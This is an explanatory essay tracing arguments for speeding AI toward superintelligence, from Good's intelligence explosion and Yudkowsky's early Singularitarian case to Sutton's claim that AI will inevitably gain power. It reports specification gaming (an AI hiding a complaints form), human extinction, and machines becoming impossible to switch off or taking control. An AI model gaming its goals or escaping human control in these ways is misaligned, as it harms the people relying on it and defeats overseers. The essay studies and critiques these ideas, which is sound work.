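# Arguments for Accelerating AI Development Toward Superintelligence and Their Intellectual History

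## What it means to argue for faster AI

People who argue for accelerating artificial intelligence think AI able to surpass humans should arrive sooner than it otherwise would. A mathematician published one such argument in 1965, and engineers, philosophers, investors and officials have made others since the 1990s. Acceleration includes both building the technology faster and opposing the laws, pauses and company policies that would slow it. Its supporters have different reasons, and some would be appalled by the reasons others give.

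### Machines that surpass people

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. One such system could prepare a company's accounts, write its software and argue its lawsuits about as well as competent professionals. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, so a machine that outdid every chemist but wrote poor contracts would not qualify. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) notes that some experts set a higher bar and require AI to exceed the combined intelligence of humanity.

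The best-known reason for expecting superintelligence to follow soon after AGI comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and it takes only a few steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
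2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would "unquestionably" follow. But the last step depends on an unstated premise that each round of improvement is not much harder than the one before.

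In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) turn that missing premise into a condition that researchers could measure. The condition concerns the efficiency of AI algorithms, meaning how little computing power a developer needs to train a model to a given standard. More efficient algorithms change how hard the next improvement is to find. They also make AI systems more capable, which matters once those systems do some of the research. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency directly changes the rate of new improvements by *a*% and raises AI capabilities by *b*%. Suppose also that a 1% rise in capabilities speeds up new improvements by *c*%. Progress then keeps accelerating, with no extra people or computing power, only if *a* + *b* × *c* is greater than 1.

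Two made-up cases show why the threshold is 1. If the total is 0.5, algorithms four times as efficient bring improvements only twice as fast, so the percentage growth rate halves and progress keeps slowing. If the total is 1.5, improvements come eight times as fast and the growth rate doubles. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found *a* on its own to be well below 1, so whether the total passes 1 depends on how much the AI systems contribute. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI tests. Each extra point on the index seemed to raise research productivity by about 9%, below the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration, though they added that the figure had been rising. Even a loop that crosses the threshold can fall back below it when computing power, data or human judgement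 runs short, so temporary acceleration need not become Good's explosion.

The Singularity is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world beyond our present ability to predict it. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that the creation of such intelligence was imminent, and compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. Vinge argued that no current model of reality could predict what came afterwards. An economist can estimate next year's wheat price because people will still be growing and eating wheat, but could not assume even that after the Singularity.

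### Whose goals the machine pursues

Good was an early advocate of speed. He opened his 1965 paper with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He added that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Researchers now call much of that condition alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. For example, a company might tell an AI system to reduce customer complaints. If the system improves the product, it is aligned with what the company wanted. If it hides the complaints form, it reduces the number of complaints without doing what the company wanted, and making the system more capable would only make it better at hiding the form.

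The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012, gives a reason to doubt that a sufficiently intelligent machine would abandon a goal because it was stupid. According to the thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence could care only about collecting postage stamps and be superb at getting them. It might understand perfectly well that people find the project pointless, yet have no reason to stop. The thesis is a claim about what is possible, not a prediction that AI systems will have strange or hostile goals, so someone can accept it and still believe that ordinary engineering will produce decent ones. People who reject the thesis and think that great intelligence brings good values have much less reason to fear rapid AI development.

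An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the future's potential value. A war that killed a hundred million people would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered, but a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might be one even if it killed no one. Amadori and colleagues describe an "extinction doctrine" about AI, whose adherents expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence and then die out or permanently lose its power.

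### The pace in late 2026

Anyone who argues for faster AI has to say faster than what, and the pace of development has been changing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the nonprofit evaluator METR about eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025 and the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Progress on messier work may have sped up less. Anthropic also redacted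 most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. Doubling labour alone then raises progress by about 46%, while doubling both raises it by 100%. METR had ruled out growth in the computing power used to train models as an explanation, but Tadepalli's objection concerns the computing power used to run experiments.

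Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecast dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They put the chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they now infer at under 4%. That is a reason to take the new evidence seriously, and maybe also to treat the new dates with caution.

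Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026) is more cautious in *Updates from METR report*, taking METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it later.

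None of these forecasts is an argument for hurrying. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher, and they want an industry-wide pause. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly asked the industry to slow down, while METR was still examining how fast Anthropic was going. Amadori and colleagues found a similar pattern in older statements. Some experts expect the first country or company with superintelligence to dominate all the others, and some expect superintelligence to escape everyone's control, but the two groups largely agree about how fast AI will advance.

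### Three claims under one name

The label "accelerationist" covers three separate claims: that AI should come sooner, that it should face fewer restraints, and that it should come even if humans lose their place as the leading form of intelligence. Many people hold more than one, but each can be held without the others, as three imagined speakers show.

An oncologist wants AGI as soon as possible because it might find treatments for patients who will otherwise die within five years. She would like the government to run a crash programme that licenses every large model and puts an inspector in every laboratory, since a disaster would deprive her patients of those treatments. She is horrified by the suggestion that machines might replace humanity, because she wants them in order to save people.

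A constitutional lawyer opposes licences for AI because he thinks a state with the power to decide who may train a model will abuse that power. He sees no benefit in hurrying, would be content if AGI took another century, and does not want to live under either machines or censors. Repealing the rules he dislikes might well bring AI sooner, but he would want the repeal even if it brought AI later.

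A philosopher believes that minds better than ours ought to inherit the future, a view called successionism. She says humanity will choose its heirs only once, so she wants decades of study first and strict international control over who may build them. She fears that a company in a hurry will hand the future to a machine that feels nothing.

An objection that defeats one of these speakers' arguments can leave the others intact. Evidence that AI will do little for cancer patients would weaken the oncologist's case but not the lawyer's. A proof that no machine can be conscious would severely damage the philosopher's case without affecting the oncologist's.

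### Other beliefs with similar names

Arguments for accelerating AI are much more specific than general optimism about technology, because they concern one technology and when it arrives. A person can support vaccines, nuclear power and cheap solar panels and still want the AI laboratories to stop.

The word "accelerationism" has a separate history. It appears in Roger Zelazny's 1967 novel *Lord of Light*, and the critic Benjamin Noys popularised it from 2010 as a name for philosophers who wanted to push capitalism further instead of resisting it. The English philosopher Nick Land, who welcomed a capitalism that would end in machines surpassing humanity, is the main link between that tradition and AI. In the 2010s Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams developed a left-wing version. Their programme, which does not require superintelligence, was to take over the technology and infrastructure built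 under capitalism, automate much of the work and use the result to move beyond capitalism.

Militant accelerationism, which shares only its name with arguments for faster AI, is a white supremacist ideology. Its followers use terrorism and sabotage to try to make society collapse, hoping to found all-white states in its place, and they have promoted attacks on power grids. Its ideas go back to American neo-Nazis of the 1970s, but they came to be called accelerationism only in the 2010s, possibly through far-right readers of Land.

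### The circles and their arguments

In the 1990s the Extropians, a circle of transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology), ran a mailing list that became a main forum for discussing superhuman AI. Around 2000 one of its younger participants, Eliezer Yudkowsky, defined a "Singularitarian" as someone who wants greater-than-human intelligence created and works to that end. Nick Land and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of staff and students at the University of Warwick, had meanwhile drawn on French philosophy and cyberpunk novels to develop their own vision of machine takeover. The group had dissolved by the early 2000s. By the time Yudkowsky founded the website LessWrong in 2009, he was warning about the technology he had once wanted to hurry. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 with a newsletter by four pseudonymous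 writers. Its name is a play on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists fear advanced AI.

These circles and their successors made quite different arguments. Some advocates point to the people who die while powerful AI is delayed. Some hold that approaching it quickly is safer than approaching it slowly, and others that AI will dominate whatever anyone does, so resisting it is futile or even unwise. A notorious 2010 post on LessWrong raised the possibility that a future AI might punish people who had failed to help build it. The founders of e/acc appealed to thermodynamics, and successionists appeal to the worth of the minds that would replace us. These arguments do not fit together especially well. For instance, if AI is certain to dominate, it is hard to see why anyone should work to speed it up.

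## The Singularitarians' case for speed and Yudkowsky's reversal

The Extropians took their name from "extropy", their word for the opposite of entropy. Many of them distrusted governments, and they hoped technology would end ageing and scarcity. They argued on their mailing list about uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer), nanotechnology, and minds so far beyond the human level that members called them Powers.

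On 18 November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, announced a new web page to the list. In *Sites* (1996) he recommended the page to all humans on Earth and quoted its interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" This meaning was interim because he did not know what life was for. Yudkowsky (1999) told the list that he had no clue what objective morality was and wanted to build superintelligences to find out.

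He explained the need for speed at more length in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000, revised April 2001). He wrote that humanity's best chance of survival was to create the Singularity as fast as possible. His four arguments for this are scattered through the document and do not all depend on the same premises.

### Four reasons to hurry

One argument was about survival:

1. Humanity cannot go on for ever with minds like its present ones, and sooner or later someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence.
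2. A superweapon is blindly destructive and could finish off the species.
3. An intelligence can have a conscience.
4. People can influence which of the two comes first.
5. So they should build the superintelligence first, and quickly.

The weapon Yudkowsky feared most was nanotechnology of the kind the engineer Eric Drexler had made famous, machines that build things molecule by molecule. Armies could use it to make weapons far worse than nuclear ones. The weak point of the argument is the third premise. The conclusion needs something close to the claim that the first intelligence built will have a conscience, which does not follow from the fact that an intelligence can have one.

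Another argument counted deaths:

1. About 150,000 people die every day.
2. A superintelligence could give everyone then alive a life without end.
3. Putting it off for a generation would leave humanity facing the same choice.
4. So delay condemns people now living to death and gains nothing.

Yudkowsky gave the daily death figure in a passage about hope. He made the point about delay in a separate passage, where he added that all four of his grandparents were alive and he would like them to stay that way. The figure comes to about 55 million deaths a year, and later writers have calculated the losses from delay more carefully. His version relies on the claim that waiting gains nothing. If a later superintelligence would be safer, the deaths still count against waiting, but they have to be weighed against a better chance for everybody else.

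His case against bans went like this:

1. If the Western democracies ban a powerful technology, someone elsewhere will develop it anyway.
2. That someone will probably be a rogue state or a terrorist group working in secret.
3. The technology is more dangerous in such hands.
4. So the democracies should not suppress its development.

Yudkowsky held to this even for nanotechnology, which he thought would inevitably lead to a short war across the whole planet. He argued that if the Allies had refused to develop nuclear weapons, they might have handed victory to Hitler or later to Stalin, though he was willing to stop such weapons from spreading once they existed. He also expected any law on nanotechnology to grow into a law on AI. But someone could accept all of this as a reason to leave researchers alone without wanting them to go any faster. The argument also omits the delay that even a partly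 effective ban might cause, since a rogue state without the rich countries' money, hardware and scientists could take decades longer.

The strangest argument was about a Singularity that kills everyone:

1. Without a superintelligence, everyone now alive will die of old age or in a nanotechnological war.
2. A superintelligence would be something better than humanity.
3. Dying in the creation of something better is less pointless than either of those deaths.
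4. So even if any superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, creating one might still be a goal that everyone could share.

Yudkowsky called this outcome the "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god associated with destruction. He hoped instead for what he called Apotheosis, endless growth for every human being, and presented the Shiva-Singularity as the best remaining option if Apotheosis proved impossible. He also insisted that anyone who accepted human extinction had to expect to die in it too. Yudkowsky (1999) had already told the list that he would, in some circumstances, give up his own life to free resources for greater minds.

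The comparison with old age does not work very well, because people who die of old age usually leave behind children, friends, or at least someone who remembers them, while extinction leaves no one. Only a war that kills everyone is a fair comparison, so the argument depends on such a war being likely.

### A plan for 2010

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky published a practical programme, *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), and told the list in *SITE* (2000) that the target date was 2010 if work began soon. In the programme, he wrote that 2005 would be better.

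Yudkowsky based the dates on estimates of when nanotechnology, AI and uploading would each arrive if work continued at its current rate and no other breakthrough intervened. He gave nanotechnology even odds of arriving by 2010, and put AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. AI would therefore arrive about ten years after nanotechnology unless people sped it up. He believed that money and programmers could bring AI forward by ten years but that nobody could bring uploading forward by thirty, so he would not wait for people to upgrade themselves first.

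The plan applied I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. It would begin with a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gained each time. Volunteers would write the core as open-source software. Companies would use it to find bugs and make programming cheaper, and the money they saved would support an AI industry that kept improving it. A new nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, would pay for the last stage, which would run on rented supercomputers. Yudkowsky guessed that it would take about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. He hoped politicians would not interfere. If they did, he thought supporters should fight or evade the regulations, and that some laws might force the project to move to Australia or even China.

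Yudkowsky described a simplified model for choosing between actions, which was to multiply the probability of each future by its value and add up the results. He said he had never done the arithmetic, because getting the relative sizes roughly right was enough to make the choice clear. In his illustration, one action has a 30% probability of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50% probability of leading to a Singularity, while for another the probabilities are 20% and 45%. If a Singularity is worth 1, a war −1 and everything else 0, the first action scores 0.20 and the second 0.25, so the second is better. This sum gives every Singularity the same value, whether the superintelligence cures everyone or kills them. Yudkowsky did this deliberately, writing that humanity was in no position to be picky about which kind it got.

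The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), opened in July 2000 and soon dropped the open-source plan in favour of a private research team. No one had built a seed AI by 2010 or even by 2015, and the nanotechnological war that Yudkowsky had expected by 2015 had not happened. Anyone who trusted those dates in 2000 had reason to accept almost any AI, at almost any risk, to prevent a war that did not happen. Someone may still build a superweapon, but that possibility sets no deadline for building AI first.

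### Objections on the list

Yudkowsky had critics from the start, and some of them had no qualms about technology. One of them, a list member who signed himself den Otter, wanted to become a Power. In March 1999 Yudkowsky had put humanity's chance of making it at no more than 30%, which was why he would take whatever kind of Singularity he could get. den Otter (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, replied that a Power was a greater danger than nanotechnology, and described the difference as "God vs monkeys with fancy toys". He argued that nanotechnology was fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people, while a Power would have intelligence beyond anyone's wildest dreams.

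He himself proposed leaving for Mars before the trouble started and continuing the research into uploading there. He thought a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could transcend himself. Another member, Michael Lorrey, called that impractical because the first uploads would be expensive. Yudkowsky (1999) answered within hours that no Singularity would save some people and kill others: "We're all in this together." The reply is strange because he was then defending a plan that might kill everyone.

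Den Otter's rule fails as a policy once a second person adopts it. If any Power other than oneself is an unacceptable threat, each follower has to stop all the others. But his ranking of the dangers does not depend on that selfishness, and a few years later Yudkowsky came to accept a similar ranking.

### Technophilia and the nanotechnology debate

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote a series of blog posts about how he had gone wrong. One of them, *Raised in Technophilia*, describes his childhood. His father used to say that if the present system had existed a century earlier, it would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle's reply to people who predicted famine and feared nuclear power. He grew up thinking of scientists and engineers as the good side in a very old battle.

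In 2008 he still thought this view had considerable evidence behind it. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year by keeping harmful drugs off the market, but causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying useful ones. Excessive caution may well kill more people than too little caution when the worst mistake hurts thousands and everyone else can learn from it, but this reasoning does not apply to a mistake that kills everyone.

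In about 1997 or 1998, Yudkowsky noticed that such mistakes were possible during an argument over whether it would be easy to defend against nanotechnological weapons. Some technophiles talked of impenetrable diamond walls. He pointed out that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon and that attackers had had the advantage since 1945. By the end of the debate, he had realised for the first time that everyone might die.

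Yudkowsky then decided to run "full steam ahead on AI" to beat nanotechnology, which, as he noted, was what he had meant to do all along. The dates support this, since in November 1996, before the debate that gave him the survival argument, he had already told the Extropians to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. The argument could be sound even though he came to the conclusion first, but he probably should have checked it harder, because he found this new reason for his old plan just as the old reason was weakening.

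### From intelligence to morality

All this time, Yudkowsky did not worry about AI itself because he was sure a superintelligence would be supremely moral. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), he traced this belief partly to arguments with his parents, who told him that experience and wisdom mattered more than intelligence. He concluded that people who played down intelligence did not understand it. Later, when someone asked how he knew a superintelligence would be moral, he took the question as another attempt to play down intelligence. He thought morality came from intelligence, since he had used his own to work out his ethics and nobody can explain the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee.

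The chimpanzee example proves less than he thought. A swindler can understand the prisoner's dilemma perfectly and still cheat. Intelligence may be necessary for some moral insights without making anyone act on them. Nick Bostrom made much the same point on the list in December 1998, in a passage that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted in his reply. Bostrom wrote that some very intelligent people are very wicked, and that he did not see why a mind above a certain threshold could no longer be bad. Yudkowsky had admitted in the same exchange that if superhuman minds were not bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem".

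He also had an argument that was supposed to work even on people who doubted that there was any such thing as morality. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008) gives it as he remembered it from 1997:

1. Either life has a meaning or it does not.
2. If it does not, every outcome is worth zero, and that possibility cannot favour one action over another.
3. So people can always act as if life has a meaning, even though they do not know what it is.
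4. Humans are still arguing about it, so the question is probably too hard for them, and they need a superintelligence to answer it.
5. So building a superintelligence is the right thing to do, if anything is.

When people said that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, Yudkowsky's answer was that either this would be the right thing to do, or nothing is right or wrong, in which case they had no grounds for complaint.

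Let *p* be the probability that an objective morality exists, and let *V* be the value of an action by its standards. Yudkowsky took the action's expected value to be *p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × 0, so only *V* mattered. In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, a member of the list objected that subjective meaning does not drop out of the equation. If values are subjective, an AI may approve of a result that a person hates, and that person should not help to build it. The zero was therefore a mistake and should be replaced by *W*, a measure of how well the action serves what people actually want. *W* is very low for an action that gets them killed, and it affects the expected value unless *p* is 1.

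Yudkowsky later saw that he had also made a more basic error, assuming that whatever reasoning would compel every possible mind must be what people mean by "right". On the list, he had come close to making this true by definition. When someone asked for a non-circular meaning of "objective morality", Yudkowsky (1999) suggested "the set of choices made by an SI", a superintelligence. By that definition a superintelligence cannot do wrong, so calling it moral doesn't help anyone predict what it will do, including whether it will leave them alive.

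### The turn to Friendly AI

Yudkowsky's own doubts began in 2000 when, as he recalled in *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he wondered whether some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life were meaningless. He had already met more or less the same objection on the list, but this time he thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute and presumably did not want to die. Yudkowsky did not want Atkins to regret what he had funded, so he began to work out how a programmer might give an AI a fallback morality in case it did not find one for itself. He called the project Friendly AI and expected it to be a patch on an otherwise sound plan.

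The patch did not slow Yudkowsky down. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), by 2001 he had given up on an open-source crash programme but still meant to start coding as soon as he had the money. He described Friendly AI as a contingency plan for the unlikely event that life had no meaning. The April 2001 revision of his principles fits this account. He wrote there that he had once been sure superintelligent meant super-ethical, and added in brackets that this was "probably true".

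An idea Yudkowsky had while working on a science fiction story finally changed his mind, as he explained in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008). He had been thinking of human intelligence and natural selection as opposites. The story needed a device that forced a chosen outcome to happen by physical law, without any thinking, and this gave him a third case to compare. All three narrow the future to a small range of possibilities, and he called anything that does this an optimization process. An AI of this kind needs a model that connects actions with their results and a function that ranks those results. If the function is changed, the machine steers just as skilfully towards a different outcome, and nothing in its design makes it prefer one that people would call good.

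He then reexamined his 1997 design and concluded that, to the extent it was coherent enough to do anything, it would have killed everyone and turned all the matter it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. That makes some sense for a machine built to pursue a goal it has yet to discover, because it would gather resources useful for almost any goal and might never have one to use them for.

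Like the orthogonality thesis, the point about steering shows only that a powerful and indifferent machine is possible. Yudkowsky later summarized his view as "AIs are not automatically nice; moral internalism is false" (quoted in Caplan 2016). Moral internalism is the theory that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is at least somewhat motivated to do it. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a point-by-point reply to Yudkowsky's case, agreed that AIs are not automatically nice. A defender of internalism could reply that a mind indifferent to morality has not really understood it, but even if that is true, a machine that fails to understand morality can still be very good at achieving its goals.

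*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) dates Yudkowsky's break with full-speed development to late 2002, when he decided that he had to stop and admit that he did not yet know how to build a safe AI. Other people in the field told him that if he delayed, projects with no interest in safety would get there first. He had once made similar arguments himself. He now answered that the best available project may still not be good enough, and that a clever argument for taking an unexamined risk does not reduce the danger.

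Readers raised the objection again under the post. One of them, apparently Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, thought that making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who did the safety work first would probably lose the race. Another replied that getting there faster is pointless without knowing that the outcome will be good. This is a good argument against rushing a design that is sure to kill everyone, but it is less convincing against someone who thinks his own design has a fair chance of a good outcome and his rival's has almost none.

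Yudkowsky's recollections need some checking, because he admitted that he could not bear to reread his old writing, that he was unsure of the order of events, and that people who had been there had already corrected him once. The surviving messages and essays support the main story. But he exaggerated in one place, when he recalled having seen movement towards superintelligence as good "without a hint of danger". By 2000 he had written openly about a superintelligence that exterminates humanity, though he had not counted this as a reason to slow down.

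### What the reversal refutes

Yudkowsky's reversal weakens the Shiva argument most. According to that argument, people should accept extinction for the sake of something better, but Yudkowsky had now concluded that his own design would have left nothing behind except unused equipment. Without the premise he gave up, it doesn't follow that a more intelligent successor would be a better one. Later successionists can avoid this problem by naming the qualities a worthy successor must have, such as consciousness, but then somebody has to make sure the machine has them.

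Without its third premise, the survival argument no longer shows that faster is safer. Suppose that hurrying raises the chance of superintelligence arriving before the superweapon from 30% to 60%, and that the superweapon kills everyone if it comes first. If every superintelligence is good, hurrying doubles humanity's chance of survival. Now suppose that a rushed superintelligence turns out well one time in ten and a careful one half the time. Hurrying then gives a 6% chance of survival, and taking care gives 15%. If the rushed one turns out well three times in ten, hurrying is better again, by 18% to 15%. These numbers are invented, but the two sides now have to argue about whether hurrying improves the odds of arriving first by more than it worsens the odds of a good superintelligence, and later race arguments mostly begin with that question.

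The argument from 150,000 deaths a day wrongly assumes that delay gains nothing. Those deaths still matter, but time spent on safety might prevent the death of everyone. How much delay that justifies depends on how much risk it removes. Yudkowsky had no estimate of that in 2002, and he stopped because he believed his existing plan would certainly fail.

Yudkowsky's reversal left his argument against bans almost unchanged, since it never depended on superintelligences being good. In 2008 he still thought that technophiles were "more or less correct" about the harm done by government regulation, though he had also lost much of his faith in science and private industry. He had stopped rushing to build superintelligence himself but had not asked governments to stop others from doing so. He also still aimed to get there first. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*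 (2013), he said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the friendliness of AI on its own, so the institute's mission was to "just go do it".

Yudkowsky came out for a ban only later. In 2023, according to the Wikipedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he called in *Time* magazine for international agreements including a total halt to AI development, and said that participating countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In 2000 he had warned that a ban in the democracies would leave the technology to rogue states. The airstrikes are meant to address that problem, but they can do so only if governments would carry them out.

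## The claim that AI will inevitably dominate

Yudkowsky's old argument against bans was that someone else would build whatever the democracies gave up. Other writers have gone further and claimed that machines will overtake humanity no matter what anyone does. They predict both that people will build AI far more capable than themselves and that this AI will end up with most of the power. The idea is older than the electronic computer, and one of the first people to publish it wanted to destroy the machines.

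### From Butler to de Garis

Samuel Butler, who later wrote the novel *Erewhon*, was a sheep farmer in New Zealand when he published *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863) in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name "Cellarius". Darwin had published his theory of evolution four years earlier, and Butler applied it to machinery. He argued that the watch had descended from thirteenth-century clocks much as one species descends from another, with human use in place of natural selection. He thought the machines' supremacy was "simply a question of time" and expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. The machines would probably treat people well, since they would need them for repairs and for producing new machines.

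He then called on everyone who wished humanity well to destroy every machine, without exception. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he took it as proof that human servitude had already begun. The letter is at least half a joke, but it has a problem that serious later versions share. If people could still destroy the machines in 1863, the machines' supremacy depended on what people did and not simply on time.

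Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told a more detailed evolutionary story in his book *Mind Children* (1988). *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book, describes how natural selection took at least three billion years to produce nervous systems that can learn. Learning is a faster kind of evolution, and printing and later inventions sped up the spread of culture. Machines that improved themselves would evolve faster still. Moravec expected them to become as complex as people within a century and then to leave humanity "usurped by its own artificial progeny", a prospect he welcomed.

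In an essay for Ars Electronica, an Austrian festival of art and technology, he explained how robots might go from servants to masters. He argued that as robots grow more competent, they have to make more decisions by themselves and slowly develop their own purposes, while people become unable to do without them. The dependence is plausible, since no large bank could now go back to paper ledgers. The claim about purposes is more doubtful, because a chess program chooses all its own moves and its goal is still only to win at chess. But dependence might be enough by itself, because people who rely on a system too much to switch it off have lost some of their power over it, whatever its purpose.

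Vernor Vinge asked in his 1993 essay whether the Singularity could be avoided. He accepted that the Singularity might be impossible, in which case he expected hardware to stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. But he argued that if it could happen, it would, even if every government understood and deeply feared the threat, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

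This is a good argument about ordinary automation, since a country that bans industrial robots will probably lose factories to one that allows them. It is weaker in the case Vinge chose, because governments that were certain a machine would destroy its owner would have no advantage to compete for. But a government that only suspected this might carry on for fear that a less cautious rival would take the risk.

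Vinge wrote that he would sometimes be more comfortable watching the Singularity from a thousand years away instead of twenty. He thought people were free to set the initial conditions, and he recommended work on tools that amplify human intelligence as an alternative route to the Singularity. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who worked on artificial brains in Japan and later China, expected a war over whether to build machines able to redesign themselves beyond human understanding. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), he called such a machine an "artilect", short for artificial intellect. He thought a world state strong enough to enforce a ban was unlikely to exist within 20 to 50 years, and that armies would refuse to stop development in case the other side built smarter robot soldiers. The two sides in the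 conflict would be the Cosmists, who wanted to build artilects, and people who wanted humans to remain dominant on Earth, whom he later called Terrans.

By the time of *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2008), he was predicting billions of deaths, based on extending a graph that runs from one million deaths in the Napoleonic wars to 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. Three wars are too few to establish a trend, and no later war has come near the curve. His estimate of the artilects' ability is weak because it relies on processing speed. He put the brain's rate at about 10<sup>16</sup> bits a second, and that of an asteroid-sized computer storing one bit on each atom at 10<sup>52</sup>, a trillion trillion trillion times as fast. But he pointed out that the best supercomputers of 2008 were already close to the brain's rate and were nowhere near intelligent.

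De Garis wrote that building artilects, his term for vastly superhuman machines, would be "inevitable, because we will choose to do it". He cited human curiosity, the size of the future robot industry and military rivalry. But he expected the Terrans, who oppose building artilects, to strike first, while they still had time to prevent it. He did not say who would win, and if the Terrans could win, artilects are not inevitable. He used to ask his audiences to vote on whether humanity should build them despite the risk, and the vote usually split between 60/40 and 40/60. He described himself as highly ambivalent.

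The meaning of "dominate" in these forecasts is also unclear. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997), Hal Finney told the Extropians that de Garis's future was somewhat like Moravec's, with the Cosmists escaping into space and the Terrans keeping the Earth. Moravec thought machines in space might leave the Earth alone for some time. During that time, the machines could dominate almost everything beyond the Earth without ruling the people on it.

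### Sutton's four premises

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on machines that learn by trial and error, has given the clearest recent version. He set it out for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Richard Sutton* (Patel, 2025):

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
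2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.
5. So power will pass to AI or to humans augmented by AI.

Sutton called the four premises "clear and sure to happen". He also thinks people should feel positive about the result, but that view is not in any of the premises.

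Humanity clearly has no unified point of view today, but the argument needs the stronger claim that humanity will stay unable to act together on AI. Governments that disagree about nearly everything else have agreed to ban particular weapons. Sutton also gives no date for the discoveries he expects, so the disunity has to last for as long as they take. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* argues that humanity is not very coordinated at present but is becoming more so, and that a civilisation that could act intentionally could choose which technologies to develop. That trend is open to dispute. A ban also has to keep working, because a single builder's success would defeat it. This is less of a problem if the work needs huge data centres, which inspectors can find, than if it needs only equipment that fits in a basement.

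Some philosophers have denied that researchers will ever work out how intelligence works. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites John Searle and Colin McGinn, who argued in the 1980s that minds may depend on biology or be beyond our understanding. Even if they are right, the conclusion that AI will inevitably dominate could still be true. Engineers have built very capable AI systems without a good theory of why they work, and a machine can take over someone's job without being intelligent in a sense that would satisfy Searle. But a failure to understand intelligence would undermine one of Sutton's own hopes, because he told Patel that we would understand the minds we design and could therefore change them.

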